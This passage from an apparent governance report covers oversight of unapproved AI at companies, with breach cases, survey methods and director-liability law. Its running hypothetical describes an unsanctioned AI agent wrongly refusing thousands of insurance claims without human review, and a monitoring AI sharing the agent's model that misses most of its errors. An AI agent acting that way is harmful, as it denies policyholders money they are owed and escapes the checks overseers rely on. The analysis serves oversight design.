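Context.ai launched its AI office software for consumers in June 2025, with agents that could act in other applications on the user's behalf. According to Context.ai's *Security Update*, the Vercel employee who signed up apparently granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have permitted this. Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 Security Breach* (2026) traces the attack to February, when a Context.ai employee downloaded scripts for the game Roblox that contained password-stealing software. In March,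 Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems and shut the intruder out. It realised only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also copied its users' tokens.

According to Vercel, the attacker used the employee's Google Workspace account to get into their Vercel account and then the company's internal systems, and decrypted settings that customers had stored with Vercel and not marked as sensitive. These settings can include database passwords and keys to other services. Vercel told the affected customers to replace them, found a few more compromised accounts when it widened its search, and closed the incident on 16 October 2026. It also published the identifier of Context.ai's Google app so that administrators elsewhere could check for it, since the compromise may have reached hundreds of users across many organisations.

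A regular review of sign-on grants could have shown Vercel the app and its broad permissions before the theft. It would not have found a tool that an employee signed up for with a personal email address. Grants often persist long after the employee set them up, as SecurityBrief UK reports, and central security teams rarely see them.

### Asking the staff

An anonymous survey can find AI use on home laptops and phones, where the company has no records. The company promises not to punish anyone for what they report before a set date, and asks which AI products they use and for which tasks. It should ask separately whether they know the policy and whether they follow it. The survey will miss employees who distrust the promise or do not know that their software contains AI.

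Researchers can protect people further by showing each person a list of statements and asking only how many are true. Some people get a list that includes a sensitive statement, and others get the same list without it. If the averages are 2.5 and 2.1, about 40% of people must have counted the sensitive statement, although nobody has admitted to it individually. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, gave a version of this test to 1,996 paid research participants and asked another 504 directly whether they had used AI to help complete a study. The method needs large groups, so it suits a company of 20,000 better than one of 200. It can estimate what share of people use unapproved AI, but it cannot identify the tools.

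### Estimating what remains hidden

Two imperfect searches can together give an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose the insurer's security team finds 120 unapproved tools in network logs, its finance team finds 80 in expense records, and 48 tools appear on both lists. Of the 80 tools in the expense records, the logs also contained 48, or 60%. If the logs caught 60% of all the tools in the company, the 120 they caught must be 60% of the total:

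120 × 80 / 48 = 200

The two teams have found 120 + 80 − 48 = 152 different tools, so about 48 remain hidden. (This equals the overlap only by coincidence.) Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 172 to 226 tools in total, or about 20 to 74 hidden ones.

The main assumption is that the searches are independent, meaning that a tool in the expense records is no more or less likely than any other to appear in the logs. In practice it is probably more likely, because people who charge a subscription to the company tend to use it openly on a company computer, and people who hide one trace often hide the other. This would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

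Suppose instead that the company has 100 paid tools and 150 free ones, and that the logs catch 60% of the paid tools but only 40% of the free ones. The logs then contain 60 of each. If the finance team finds 80 of the paid tools, about 48 of them will be in the logs. These counts match the original example, but the true total is 250 and the number of hidden tools is 98, about twice the estimate.

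The estimate can also be too high. If staff with expense accounts mostly work on the road and use their phones, the overlap will be too small. Poor matching also reduces the overlap. If eight of the shared tools appear under different names and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 240. Where the records are clean, however, the estimate is usually too low, and a cautious company would treat 200 as a minimum.

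The company can check the estimate of 200 tools against the staff survey. If the teams have found 152 of them, about a quarter of the tools that employees mention should be ones the teams had missed. If half are, the estimate is much too low.

### Banning AI or offering an approved tool

In the Melbourne survey, rule-breaking such as uploading company information to public tools was more common where employers had rules on AI. Among employees who used AI, 67% reported such behaviour where the employer banned generative AI, 56% where a policy guided its use, and 33% where there was no policy. The survey report concludes that outright bans may be ineffective.

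The comparison is weaker than it looks. Only about 6% of employees said their employer had banned AI, and the figure covers only AI users, so it leaves out employees who obeyed a ban by not using AI. Those who remain are quite likely to be breaking a rule. Some companies will also have banned AI because their staff were already misusing it, so the ban may not have caused the misuse.

Samsung's semiconductor division lifted a block on ChatGPT on 11 March 2023, as Jeong (2023) reported in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*. The company told staff to watch information security and not to enter private information, so the engineers responsible for the three leaks that followed had been warned, though vaguely. After the leaks, Samsung capped each question at 1,024 bytes, about 170 words of English, and opened disciplinary investigations. The cap stops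 staff from pasting in a whole program, but they could still enter a short trade secret.

Samsung imposed the ban in a May memo that threatened to fire violators, according to Gordon (2023) in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. The company later called the ban temporary and promised to build its own tools. KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* reports that the semiconductor division, where the leaks had happened, restricted the tools without banning them entirely.

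Three years later, in June 2026, Samsung's consumer devices division approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude after a trial with about 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) says that every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea would get the business version of ChatGPT, with data protection and controls over user access. By 2026 Samsung could buy versions with better security and had come to see AI as essential to its business, so the reversal does not prove that the ban had failed to stop leaks.

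The evidence on why people go around the rules is better. In Microsoft's survey, 28% said their company provided no approved option, and TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63% of BlackFog's respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight when there was no approved option. An approved tool would remove that excuse. But 41% of Microsoft's respondents said they chose unapproved tools because they were used to them at home, and an approved tool that was worse than those would not change the habit.

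Offering an approved alternative therefore seems the better general policy, especially since a ban pushes use onto personal devices, where the company cannot see it. The evidence for this is suggestive and comes largely from surveys. A company could get stronger evidence by giving the approved tool to some departments a few months before others and comparing how much traffic each group sends to unapproved services. Narrow bans still make sense where a mistake could seriously hurt someone, as in the child protection department that OVIC ordered to block a range of AI tools.

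### Legal limits on monitoring staff

Employers may usually monitor their own networks and devices, but many must tell staff first. Delaware's labour code requires employers to give notice before monitoring the email or internet use of employees in the state, so a company that is only registered there may not have to comply. New York has required employers to give new employees written notice since 2022. American federal law also generally forbids breaking into someone's account with an outside provider, so a security team may not log in to an employee's personal chatbot account to see what they typed.

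European law is stricter about monitoring employees. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a lawful reason to monitor staff, must tell them, and may collect only the data it needs for that purpose. Consent is a weak basis because employees can seldom refuse freely. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had dismissed him after reading his private messages on a work account. The court found that the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he knew how closely his employer was watching, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say before the company introduces technology that can monitor them.

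These rules favour logging which services employees contact over reading what they type. Prompts can contain medical details or complaints about a manager, and a company can usually learn that a team has connected an agent to the claims system without reading them. If the log shows a serious risk, the company can investigate that case more closely.

An amnesty binds only the company, so it cannot stop a regulator from acting or a victim from suing. If a survey answer reveals that someone pasted customers' personal data into a public chatbot, the company may have 72 hours to report the breach under the GDPR.

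### Sorting uses by possible harm

A list of 152 tools is too long to be useful to a board. *Red Flags Everywhere!*, by the law firm MoFo, recommends that management keep an inventory of AI uses and rank them by risk, regulatory status and importance to the business. Its examples of high-ranking uses include regulated decisions, safety-critical work and output that customers see. It reserves the most structured board attention for uses that are both high-risk and mission-critical.

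The ranking should apply to each use, because one product can be harmless in one department and dangerous in another. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten a presentation creates little risk, but if a recruiter asks the same chatbot to choose which applicants to reject, the company may break discrimination law. For each use, the person doing the ranking needs to know whether the AI can take actions or only answer questions, what data it receives, whom a mistake would hurt and which laws apply.

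At the insurer, the agent that denies claims would rank at the top, since it acts without a person checking, affects policyholders' money and does work that state law regulates. Only 40 people use it, so a ranking by number of users would have put it near the bottom. The head of customer service could handle the chatbot that drafts customer replies for staff to check, and the shortened presentations need only a line in the inventory.

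The estimated 48 hidden tools are not equally important, so the insurer should also identify the decisions that could do the most harm and look for signs that software is making them. An employee's account that refuses 300 claims overnight deserves investigation, even if no AI tool appears in the logs or expense records.

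## Building a reporting system and acting on its warnings

A security team that finds an unapproved AI agent refusing insurance claims can limit the damage only if its report reaches someone who can overrule the claims department. Delaware's courts have not specified what a reporting system must include, but their decisions, the best known of which involves an ice cream maker, mark the limits fairly well.

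### Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, makes ice cream and little else. Its shareholder Jack Marchand later alleged in a complaint that inspectors had repeatedly found unsafe conditions at its plants from 2009 onwards. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) lists condensation dripping into cartons, ripped ingredient containers and a spider's web near the ingredients. Tests also found listeria, a bacterium that can kill people who eat contaminated food, five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

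Managers saw these results, but the board did not. The minutes of its meetings from January to April 2014 contain nothing about listeria. In September an executive told the directors that a recent sanitation audit by an outside firm had gone well. That was the only time anyone raised food safety with them before the outbreak.

On 13 February 2015 Texas health officials notified Blue Bell that samples of its products had tested positive for listeria. The board met six days later and did not discuss the results. The company began a limited recall on 23 February, and the directors heard about the problem two days later. They left the response to management and in late March passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and staff. Blue Bell did not recall all its products until 20 April. Eight people in Kansas and Texas had fallen ill, and three died. The company shut its plants, laid off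 more than a third of its workforce and, short of cash, accepted an investment that diluted its existing shareholders.

The Court of Chancery dismissed Marchand's suit in 2018. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and government inspections, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations, so the judge thought Marchand was really complaining about how well the system worked. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed in June 2019. Leo Strine, then its chief justice, reasoned that the manual, audits and inspections informed managers, but nothing required managers to inform the board. He reasoned that the briefings were not enough either, because managers at every company discuss operations with the board, and no board could fail a test that this satisfied.

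On the facts alleged, Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time for it and did not require managers to pass on safety reports. Strine also explained that shareholders usually lose such cases because the company can normally point to a committee responsible for the risk, a rule requiring regular reports on it to the board, or outside monitors and auditors whom the board uses. He listed these as alternatives, so a board that has even one of them, and pays attention to it, will probably defeat a claim that it had no system.

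The ruling let the suit proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true, and the case took almost seven more years to reach trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), a special committee of the board investigated, decided to pursue the claims itself and in 2024 returned them to Marchand's estate. Meanwhile, Paul Kruse, the chief executive during the outbreak, had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a fine. Most companies settle oversight suits with insurers' money, but Blue Bell's leaders went to trial without that insurance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026).

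The trial, the first of an oversight claim in the Court of Chancery, opened on 24 February 2026. Andy Kollman, a former quality control manager, testified that the company found possible listeria in its products in 2011, after the US Army had complained about bacteria in samples. The chief executive then stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale, according to *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (Kay, 2026). Kruse testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes, according to *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (Kay, 2026). If the directors were among the leaders who read the reports, his testimony weakens the claim that they had no system but strengthens the claim that they ignored warnings.

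Testimony ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) rated a win for the directors highly probable, but noted that their evidence had raised doubts in court about whether the company had a real system for monitoring warnings. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Until it does, every Delaware ruling on what counts as a system comes from an early stage of a case, when judges take the shareholders' allegations as true.

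### Clovis and the figures that directors misread

Later in 2019 the Court of Chancery considered the board of Clovis Oncology, which did receive reports. The company had no drug on the market and depended on a lung cancer treatment then in clinical trials. Under the trial's rules, a shrinking tumour counted as a response only if a later scan confirmed it. Managers published a response rate of about 60% that included unconfirmed responses, and the true rate was roughly half that. When the company disclosed this in November 2015, its shares lost about 70% of their value.

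The shareholders alleged that the directors had reports showing that the published rate broke the trial's rules, but did nothing. The court allowed the claim to proceed under the ignored-warnings branch. It accepted that the duty of oversight "does not demand omniscience", but the drug was the company's whole business and the rules were clear.

*Clovis* is relevant to AI because a director can read a figure every quarter without knowing what it measures. "Errors our AI caught" and "errors our AI made" look alike on a slide. A director can ask which of the two a figure measures, and whether the law or the company's own rules define that figure differently, without understanding how the model works.

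### Boeing in 2021 and Boeing in 2026

The two Boeing cases are close to a controlled comparison because they had the same judge, company and central risk, but the reporting to the board had changed.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the shareholders' claim against the directors proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The shareholders alleged that no committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that managers decided what to tell the directors and mostly gave them good news. Like Blue Bell, Boeing pointed to its dealings with the federal regulator, but these did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (*Boeing*, 2021) placed the ruling in a series in which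 independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster.

The suit ended in a settlement that changed how the board worked. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, with a safety organisation reporting to it. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Its reports covered defects, supplier problems and concerns raised by staff. The company aimed to tell directors about a serious safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, or as soon as practicable. The full board discussed safety at every meeting.

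On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets and had not put the bolts back. Nobody on the job was experienced with door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work. Investigators later described the failures as systemic.

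Shareholders sued again, citing "dozens" of red flags in the reports to the board. Zurn (2026), a Delaware Supreme Court justice sitting in the lower court, dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on 13 August. She found that the reports showed directors monitoring safety, and that a known general risk does not become evidence of bad faith just because it later causes a loss.

Commentators disagree about how much the ruling changed the law. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) describes it as narrowing the law, while the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) says it reaffirms that directors owe a good-faith effort, not perfection. The second reading fits better, since *Stone* had already protected directors whose compliance system failed. The new part is Zurn's treatment of warnings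 that a board sees regularly and in large numbers.

### What makes a warning a red flag

The Boeing shareholders recited routine reports for 95 pages of their complaint. Zurn sorted the alleged warnings by asking whether each concerned a breach of the law, whether the directors knew enough to recognise the breach, and whether that breach resembled the harm that followed.

Reports about inexperienced workers and late parts did not support an oversight claim because they described business risk. Reports of debris left inside aircraft and poor control of tools were closer to legal compliance problems, but nothing connected them to the door plug.

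The hardest category was paperwork. Federal rules required Boeing to record the removal of parts, and the bolts were forgotten partly because that record was missing. Annual reports to directors had mentioned letters of investigation and formal notices from the regulator, but the claim failed because the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what those notices were about.

Zurn also gave weight to what managers were doing. Some employees were certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly, and according to the 2023 report to directors, corrective work had "not yet" produced meaningful improvement. She regarded this as a problem that managers were working on, and called such warnings "yellow flags". Under the duty of oversight, a weak response still counts as a response if it is made in good faith, though a shareholder might reasonably object that a breach lasting three years calls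 for more than another training programme.

Her approach can fairly be criticized for rewarding vague reports under the ignored-warnings branch, because the directors were safer having read that the regulator had sent letters than they would have been if they had read the letters. A board that asked for vague reports to stay ignorant would be acting in bad faith, but shareholders would find that very hard to prove.

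A formal warning letter from a regulator is easier to build a claim on because it identifies the company, the factory and the rule, leaving directors little to infer. The US Food and Drug Administration sent one to Teligent, a maker of generic drugs, in 2019 about conditions at its New Jersey factory. The company went bankrupt in 2021, and a trustee sued its former directors and officers over compliance with drug-safety rules. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) covers the September 2025 ruling that let the claims continue.

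However, *Teligent* is weaker support for shareholders than it looks. The trustee controlled the bankrupt company's claims, so he did not have to show that its directors were unfit to decide whether to sue. He only had to show that his claims were conceivable. The Boeing shareholders had to give specific facts suggesting that at least half the board faced a substantial likelihood of liability or could not judge the matter impartially for some other reason.

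For unapproved AI, Zurn's approach and *Marchner* both suggest that a list of unregistered tools is at most a yellow flag. A report that one of those tools is refusing claims that state law requires the company to pay is a red flag, provided it reaches the directors in a form that makes the violation clear.

### Building the system

The insurer should begin with the law that AI could cause it to break, which is mainly the law on paying claims. A board committee takes responsibility for lawful claims handling, and its written terms of reference cover decisions that software makes or influences. This is safer than creating an AI committee that studies the technology but never looks at claims.

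The company then decides who reports. The head of claims should explain the figures but should not be their only source, since Blue Bell's directors relied for information on the executives who ran the plants. At the insurer, the chief compliance officer could report on claims and the head of information security on the AI found in searches. Both should meet the committee at least once a year without the chief executive in the room, and either should be able to call its chair at any time.

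Quarterly reports are frequent enough for trends. They are too slow for an agent that refuses thousands of claims a month, so some events have to reach the committee at once. The company should write these down in advance, because managers who choose case by case tend to pass on what is flattering, as the Blue Bell executive did with the sanitation audit. A workable list for the insurer would be:

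- any letter from a regulator alleging or asking about unlawful claims handling, in full and within two working days
- any AI found to be refusing claims without a person checking
- any staff report alleging that the company is refusing valid claims, with the name removed
- any refusal rate or audit result above a limit that the committee has set
- any decision by managers to keep an unapproved high-risk tool running while they review it

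Directors need the full text of a regulator's letter because of what happened with Boeing's notices. Directors who see only a count of the letters may be safer in court, but they cannot tell whether anything is wrong.

Someone outside the claims department must then test whether the system works. Boeing's reports to directors mentioned the Gold Coin programme, in which the company hid objects in aircraft to see whether inspectors would find them. The insurer's internal auditors could do the same by connecting a harmless unapproved agent to a copy of the claims system. They would record how many days pass before the security team notices it and how many more before the committee hears. If either never happens, the committee learns from the test, before a policyholder is harmed, that its system does not work.

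The minutes should record a director's question, the answer, the action the committee wanted, the person responsible and the date for reporting back. They need not be verbatim. The next meeting should open with those actions, because a follow-up is easy to lose when nobody is responsible for it, as happened with the second cybersecurity briefing to SolarWinds' board committee.

Two published standards help with the work below the board. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance on keeping an inventory of AI systems and measuring and managing the risks of each. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, including internal audits and reviews by top management, and outside firms can certify that a company meets them. Either would save the insurer from inventing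 its own procedures. However, a certificate would not prove that the board was monitoring anything, just as Blue Bell's compliance with food regulations did not.

### A sample quarterly report

Suppose the insurer decides 100,000 claims a month across ten units and normally refuses 8% of them. The 40-person team handles about 10,000 water-damage claims a month. Its unapproved agent wrongly refuses 2,000 a month on top of the usual 800. That makes 14,000 wrongly refused claims over seven months, and refunds and penalties averaging about $4,300 per claim produce the $60 million loss.

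At the end of the agent's third month, a good report to the committee could fit on one page:

| Measure | This quarter | Last quarter | Limit that requires an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims refused, whole company | 30,000 of 300,000 (10%) | 24,000 of 300,000 (8%) | 11% |
| Highest refusal rate in any unit | 28% (water damage) | 9% (motor) | 15% |
| Wrong refusals in a random sample of 200 | 43 | 4 | 10 |
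| Unapproved AI tools found | 152 | No search | None set |
| Unapproved tools known to refuse claims unchecked | 0 | No search | 1 |
| Regulators' letters about claims handling | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The searches for AI have not found the agent because it works through an employee's login. A committee that looked only at the AI figures would see 152 tools and no emergency. The company-wide refusal rate has risen by two percentage points but is still under its limit, because the other nine units hide the change. Both the rate for each unit and the sample show it immediately.

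The sample also takes little work. Internal auditors pick 200 refused claims at random and decide each one again without seeing the original reasons, which takes 100 hours at half an hour a claim. Finding 43 errors suggests that about 21.5% of all refusals, or roughly 6,450 claims, were wrong. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 16% to 28%, but even at 16%, nearly 5,000 policyholders would have been wrongly refused. The auditors can tell the directors that the company appears to be breaking the law without knowing that an AI was responsible or understanding how it works.

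If the committee demanded an explanation and the company stopped the agent a month later, it would avoid the last three months of refusals, worth about $26 million.

### Seven months at the insurer

Suppose the insurer had neither the sample nor the breakdown by unit, and its directors saw only the company-wide refusal rate. It does have a complaints desk, an ethics line and a rule that regulators' letters go to the committee.

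| When | What happens | Who knows | What doing nothing would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | The team connects the agent | The team | Nothing about anyone higher up |
| Month 2 | A customer complains that a refusal arrived seconds after the claim | Complaints staff | An ordinary lapse |
| End of month 3 | The committee sees refusals rise from 8% to 10% | Directors | Carelessness at most |
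| Month 4 | A team member tells the ethics line that software is refusing valid claims and nobody checks | Compliance officer, head of claims | Bad faith by an officer who understood the tip |
| Month 5 | The state regulator writes about 30 refusals that appear to break the claims law | Lawyers, then directors | The start of a case for bad faith by directors |
| End of month 6 | The committee meets | Directors | A strong case, if nobody raises the letter |
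| End of month 7 | The company discovers the agent and stops it | Everyone | |

The complaint in month 2 would look important in hindsight, because nobody can assess a water-damage claim in seconds. At the time it would be one of thousands, and no court would expect it to reach a director. The rise in refusals at the end of month 3 is a yellow flag that deserves a question, but refusals can rise for lawful reasons, such as a storm that produces many claims the policies exclude.

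The staff tip affects the officers' legal position first, because it describes both the breach and its cause. A head of claims who understood it and kept quiet would probably be acting in bad faith from that point. The directors do not know about the tip, so it does not yet count against them. If the insurer had adopted the list of events above, the tip would have reached them in month 4. They could then have asked for an investigation and waited a reasonable time for the result, because the tip might be mistaken.

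The regulator's letter in month 5 is the turning point for the directors because it comes from outside the company, describes a possible breach of a law central to the business, and concerns the same refusals that later cause the loss. No ruling sets a deadline for responding, and one week without action would prove nothing. The inference that the directors chose not to act grows stronger with each opportunity they let pass, so the meeting at the end of month 6 matters more than the date on the letter. If the minutes of that meeting do not mention the letter, a judge could reasonably draw that inference.

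As in *Walgreens*, the directors' response does not have to succeed. Boeing's safety committee met within a day of the door plug accident and twice more in the following week, and some of its members planned to join an inspection of the factory. Blue Bell's board, by contrast, responded to a spreading recall with a resolution supporting its managers. The insurer's committee would be well protected if it asked why the 30 claims were refused, set a date for the answer and had someone outside the claims department check. If that check had led the company to stop the agent by the end of month 5, the company would have avoided two months of losses, about $17 million.

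### How reporting systems fail

A company can have a policy, a committee and a training course without anyone learning anything from them. Blue Bell's sanitation manual is one example, and an AI policy that staff sign once a year could be another. A quick check is to trace how far up the company one real incident was reported, such as an employee pasting customer data into a chatbot. If it went no further than a manager who dealt with it informally, the company is not following its written procedure.

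Boards can also receive too much information. A committee that spent only two minutes on each of the insurer's 152 unapproved tools would need more than five hours. Directors who receive everything will skim, and managers can disclose bad news in an appendix where it is easily missed. Agreeing on limits in advance helps because managers can then report the exceptions on the first page. A committee should also record why it set each limit, so that a later committee cannot quietly raise it to hide a problem.

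Boeing's board had far more information than Blue Bell's, but an aircraft still left the factory without four bolts. The court asked whether the directors were trying in good faith, not whether the reporting made aircraft safer. A company that designs its reporting system only to satisfy the court could protect its directors while still serving its customers badly.

Monitoring by AI can fail in a way that is harder to see. Suppose the insurer uses a second AI system to check refusals, and it catches 70% of the mistakes people make. Before the agent came into use, 160 of the company's 8,000 monthly refusals were wrong, and the monitor caught 112. The agent then adds 2,000 wrong refusals a month. If the monitor uses the same underlying model, it may misread the policy wording in the same way and catch only 5% of them, or 100. The directors would see the number of errors caught each month rise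 from 112 to 212 and might conclude that the monitor was working better, although the number it missed had risen from 48 to 1,948.

Matera's suggested warning sign, a sharp drop in alerts, would not help here because alerts have almost doubled. Rechecking a sample of the refusals that the monitor passes would help. If we ignore false alarms, the monitor now passes 9,788 refusals a month, and about 20% of them are wrong, compared with 0.6% before. A person rechecking 100 of them would expect to find about 20 errors, up from one at most. Someone who does not rely on the monitor should therefore do the check, and the report should give the share of errors the monitor misses as well as the number it catches.

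### Whether more reports help the plaintiffs

Some directors and their lawyers worry that any report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Delaware law lets shareholders demand certain company records before they sue, and the Boeing plaintiffs built their complaint from records they obtained that way. A director might conclude that it is safest not to have reports written at all.

Zurn warned that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty", and refused to hold directors liable for doing what the duty of oversight requires. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon read the ruling the same way in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, and advise directors to review whether their monitoring gives them meaningful oversight.

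The other cases support her answer, with one qualification. Marchand also used records, which helped him because they contained so little about food safety. A board that keeps no records therefore lets shareholders argue that it had no system. A worried director could cite *Clovis*, where the reports themselves showed the alleged breach and the directors' knowledge of it. But those directors were hurt because they read the reports and did nothing. A report about a serious breach is dangerous to a board that does not intend to respond, and the law is meant to create roughly that incentive.

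The protection is also limited to oversight claims. Boeing faces separate federal suits alleging that it misled investors about safety, and some of those claims survived motions to dismiss. In such a suit, an internal report can show that the company knew its public statements were wrong. If the insurer had told investors that a person reviews every refused claim, the staff tip in month 4 would be evidence against it, however well the committee responded. The company can deal with that risk by having whoever drafts its public statements read the committee's reports first.

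## Duties of care and named senior managers outside Delaware

When refusals at the hypothetical insurer rose from 8% to 10% of claims, directors who asked no questions were careless at most, and Delaware directors are seldom personally liable for carelessness. In Britain and Australia, carelessness is itself a breach of duty. Section 232 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 and section 199A of Australia's Corporations Act 2001 void company clauses that excuse directors from liability for it in advance. Banks and insurers in both countries also operate under senior manager regimes, which make one named person answerable for each area.

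### The British duty of care and skill

Section 174 of the Companies Act holds a director to the standard of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge, skill and experience that the director's job calls for. If the director knows more than that, the standard rises to match. A former software engineer on an insurer's board therefore has to use what they know about software, while a colleague who has never understood computers must still meet the standard for the job.

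A single careless act can make a director personally liable. Mr D'Jan, who ran a small London company, signed a fire insurance form that his broker had filled in wrongly, without reading it. When the company's stock burned, the insurer refused to pay. In *Re D'Jan of London* (1994), the court held him negligent but reduced what he owed under a power to relieve directors who have acted honestly and reasonably.

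Cases of unapproved AI more often involve a failure to supervise other people, and the leading British case on that failure concerns a rogue trader. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson lost £827 million on unauthorised trades in its Singapore office. Leeson ran both the trading desk and the office that settled its trades, so he could hide the losses in an error account. An internal audit had warned about this double role in 1994. He also reported very large profits from trading that should have carried little risk and earned little money.

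In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the High Court banned three of the bank's former directors from running companies for between four and six years. The judge, Jonathan Parker, reasoned that each director must maintain enough knowledge of the business to do their job. Directors may delegate work and, within reason, trust the people who do it, but they must still supervise them. How closely they must do so depends on the business and the director's role.

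Leeson's trading resembles the work of an unapproved AI agent in that the results looked good to his superiors. The longest ban went to Ron Baker, who was responsible for the trading and had not understood how it could produce such profits. An executive whose claims backlog disappears within a month has a similar reason to ask how it happened.

*Barings* shows what directors have to do, but not when they owe damages. The court was deciding whether the three men were unfit to run a company, which requires more serious incompetence than a single lapse. But a company or its liquidator can sue directors for losses caused by ordinary carelessness.

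### Australia's section 180

Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and officers to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the same position at the same company. The main practical difference from the British duty is that a public regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), enforces it and can ask a court for financial penalties and bans without waiting for the company to sue.

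ASIC's best-known win is *ASIC v Healey* (2011). The directors of Centro, a shopping centre owner, had approved accounts that showed about A$2 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. They had relied on their managers and the outside auditor, who had also missed the error. The court still held that the directors had breached section 180, because they knew about the debts and would have caught the error by reading the accounts with ordinary attention. The chief executive paid A$30,000, the chief financial officer received a two-year ban, and the non-executive directors, who hold no management job in the company, received no penalty beyond the finding of breach.

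*ASIC v Bekier* (2026), the case about the casino company Star Entertainment, concerned how far directors must look into other people's work. Star earned billions of dollars in turnover from Suncity, a junket operator that brought wealthy gamblers to its casinos, and kept dealing with Suncity despite reports of criminal links. Star also let customers fund gambling with China UnionPay cards, which the card company prohibited, and misled its own bank about what the payments were for. According to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026), this was the first case brought against a whole board under the duty of care over its oversight of non-financial risk.

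In March 2026, Australia's Federal Court cleared all seven of Star Entertainment's non-executive directors and found against the two executives who had gone to trial. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, did not properly deal with a KPMG report on weaknesses in the casino's money-laundering controls and did not take the card problem to the board. Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, failed to warn the board properly about Suncity.

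| Star executive | Penalty | Ban from managing corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | A$700,000 | 6 years |
| Paula Martin, chief legal and risk officer | A$400,000 | 7 years |
| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore, chief financial officer | A$60,000 | 9 months |

Hawkins and Theodore admitted their breaches before the trial. Bekier and Martin filed appeals on 14 July 2026, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), so the findings against them may change. ASIC did not appeal the ruling that cleared the non-executives.

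*Section 180 in action*, by the law firm Mallesons, makes two points that matter for unapproved AI. Bekier invoked Australia's business judgment rule, but the rule protects only conscious decisions, and he had testified that he never turned his mind to the matter. An executive who never considered whether staff were using AI would lose the defence for the same reason. Martin had told the chief executive about some of the problems, but that did not discharge her duty, because she reported directly to the chair and should have told the board.

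### A director who never asked about AI

Some lawyers think the answer is already clear. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal for registering AI agents, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that unapproved agents are now in use inside most organisations and that directors must maintain systems that report material risks to them. They conclude that harm from such agents falls within what a director ought to know. They cite section 174, section 180 and *Healey*, along with *Caremark* and *Marchand*.

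The argument moves too quickly from a foreseeable risk to a breach. The judge in the Star case, Michael Lee, held that non-executives may rely on managers without checking their work until they know something that would make a prudent director suspicious. "Should have known" means what a careful person would have worked out from the information they already had, not everything that an inquiry would have turned up. ASIC also had to show what a reasonable director would have done, and it lost on several points because it had exaggerated the danger or proposed too drastic a response.

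Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it might prevent, and asking about AI takes little effort. A director in 2020 could reasonably have gone without asking. By late 2026, with large surveys finding that much of the workforce uses unapproved tools, a board that has never asked where AI affects its customers will find it harder to defend that as reasonable. No British or Australian court appears to have decided this question.

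Even if failing to ask is a breach, it may not have caused the loss. The insurer's search for AI missed the agent, so if the directors had asked what AI the company used, they would have received a list that omitted it. Directors who didn't ask that question could therefore owe nothing for the $60 million under section 174. Directors who never asked how the company was handling claims would be much more exposed, since a breakdown of refusals by unit would have revealed the problem in the first month. An Australian regulator has an easier task than a company seeking damages, because it can obtain a penalty without proving that the breach caused a particular loss.

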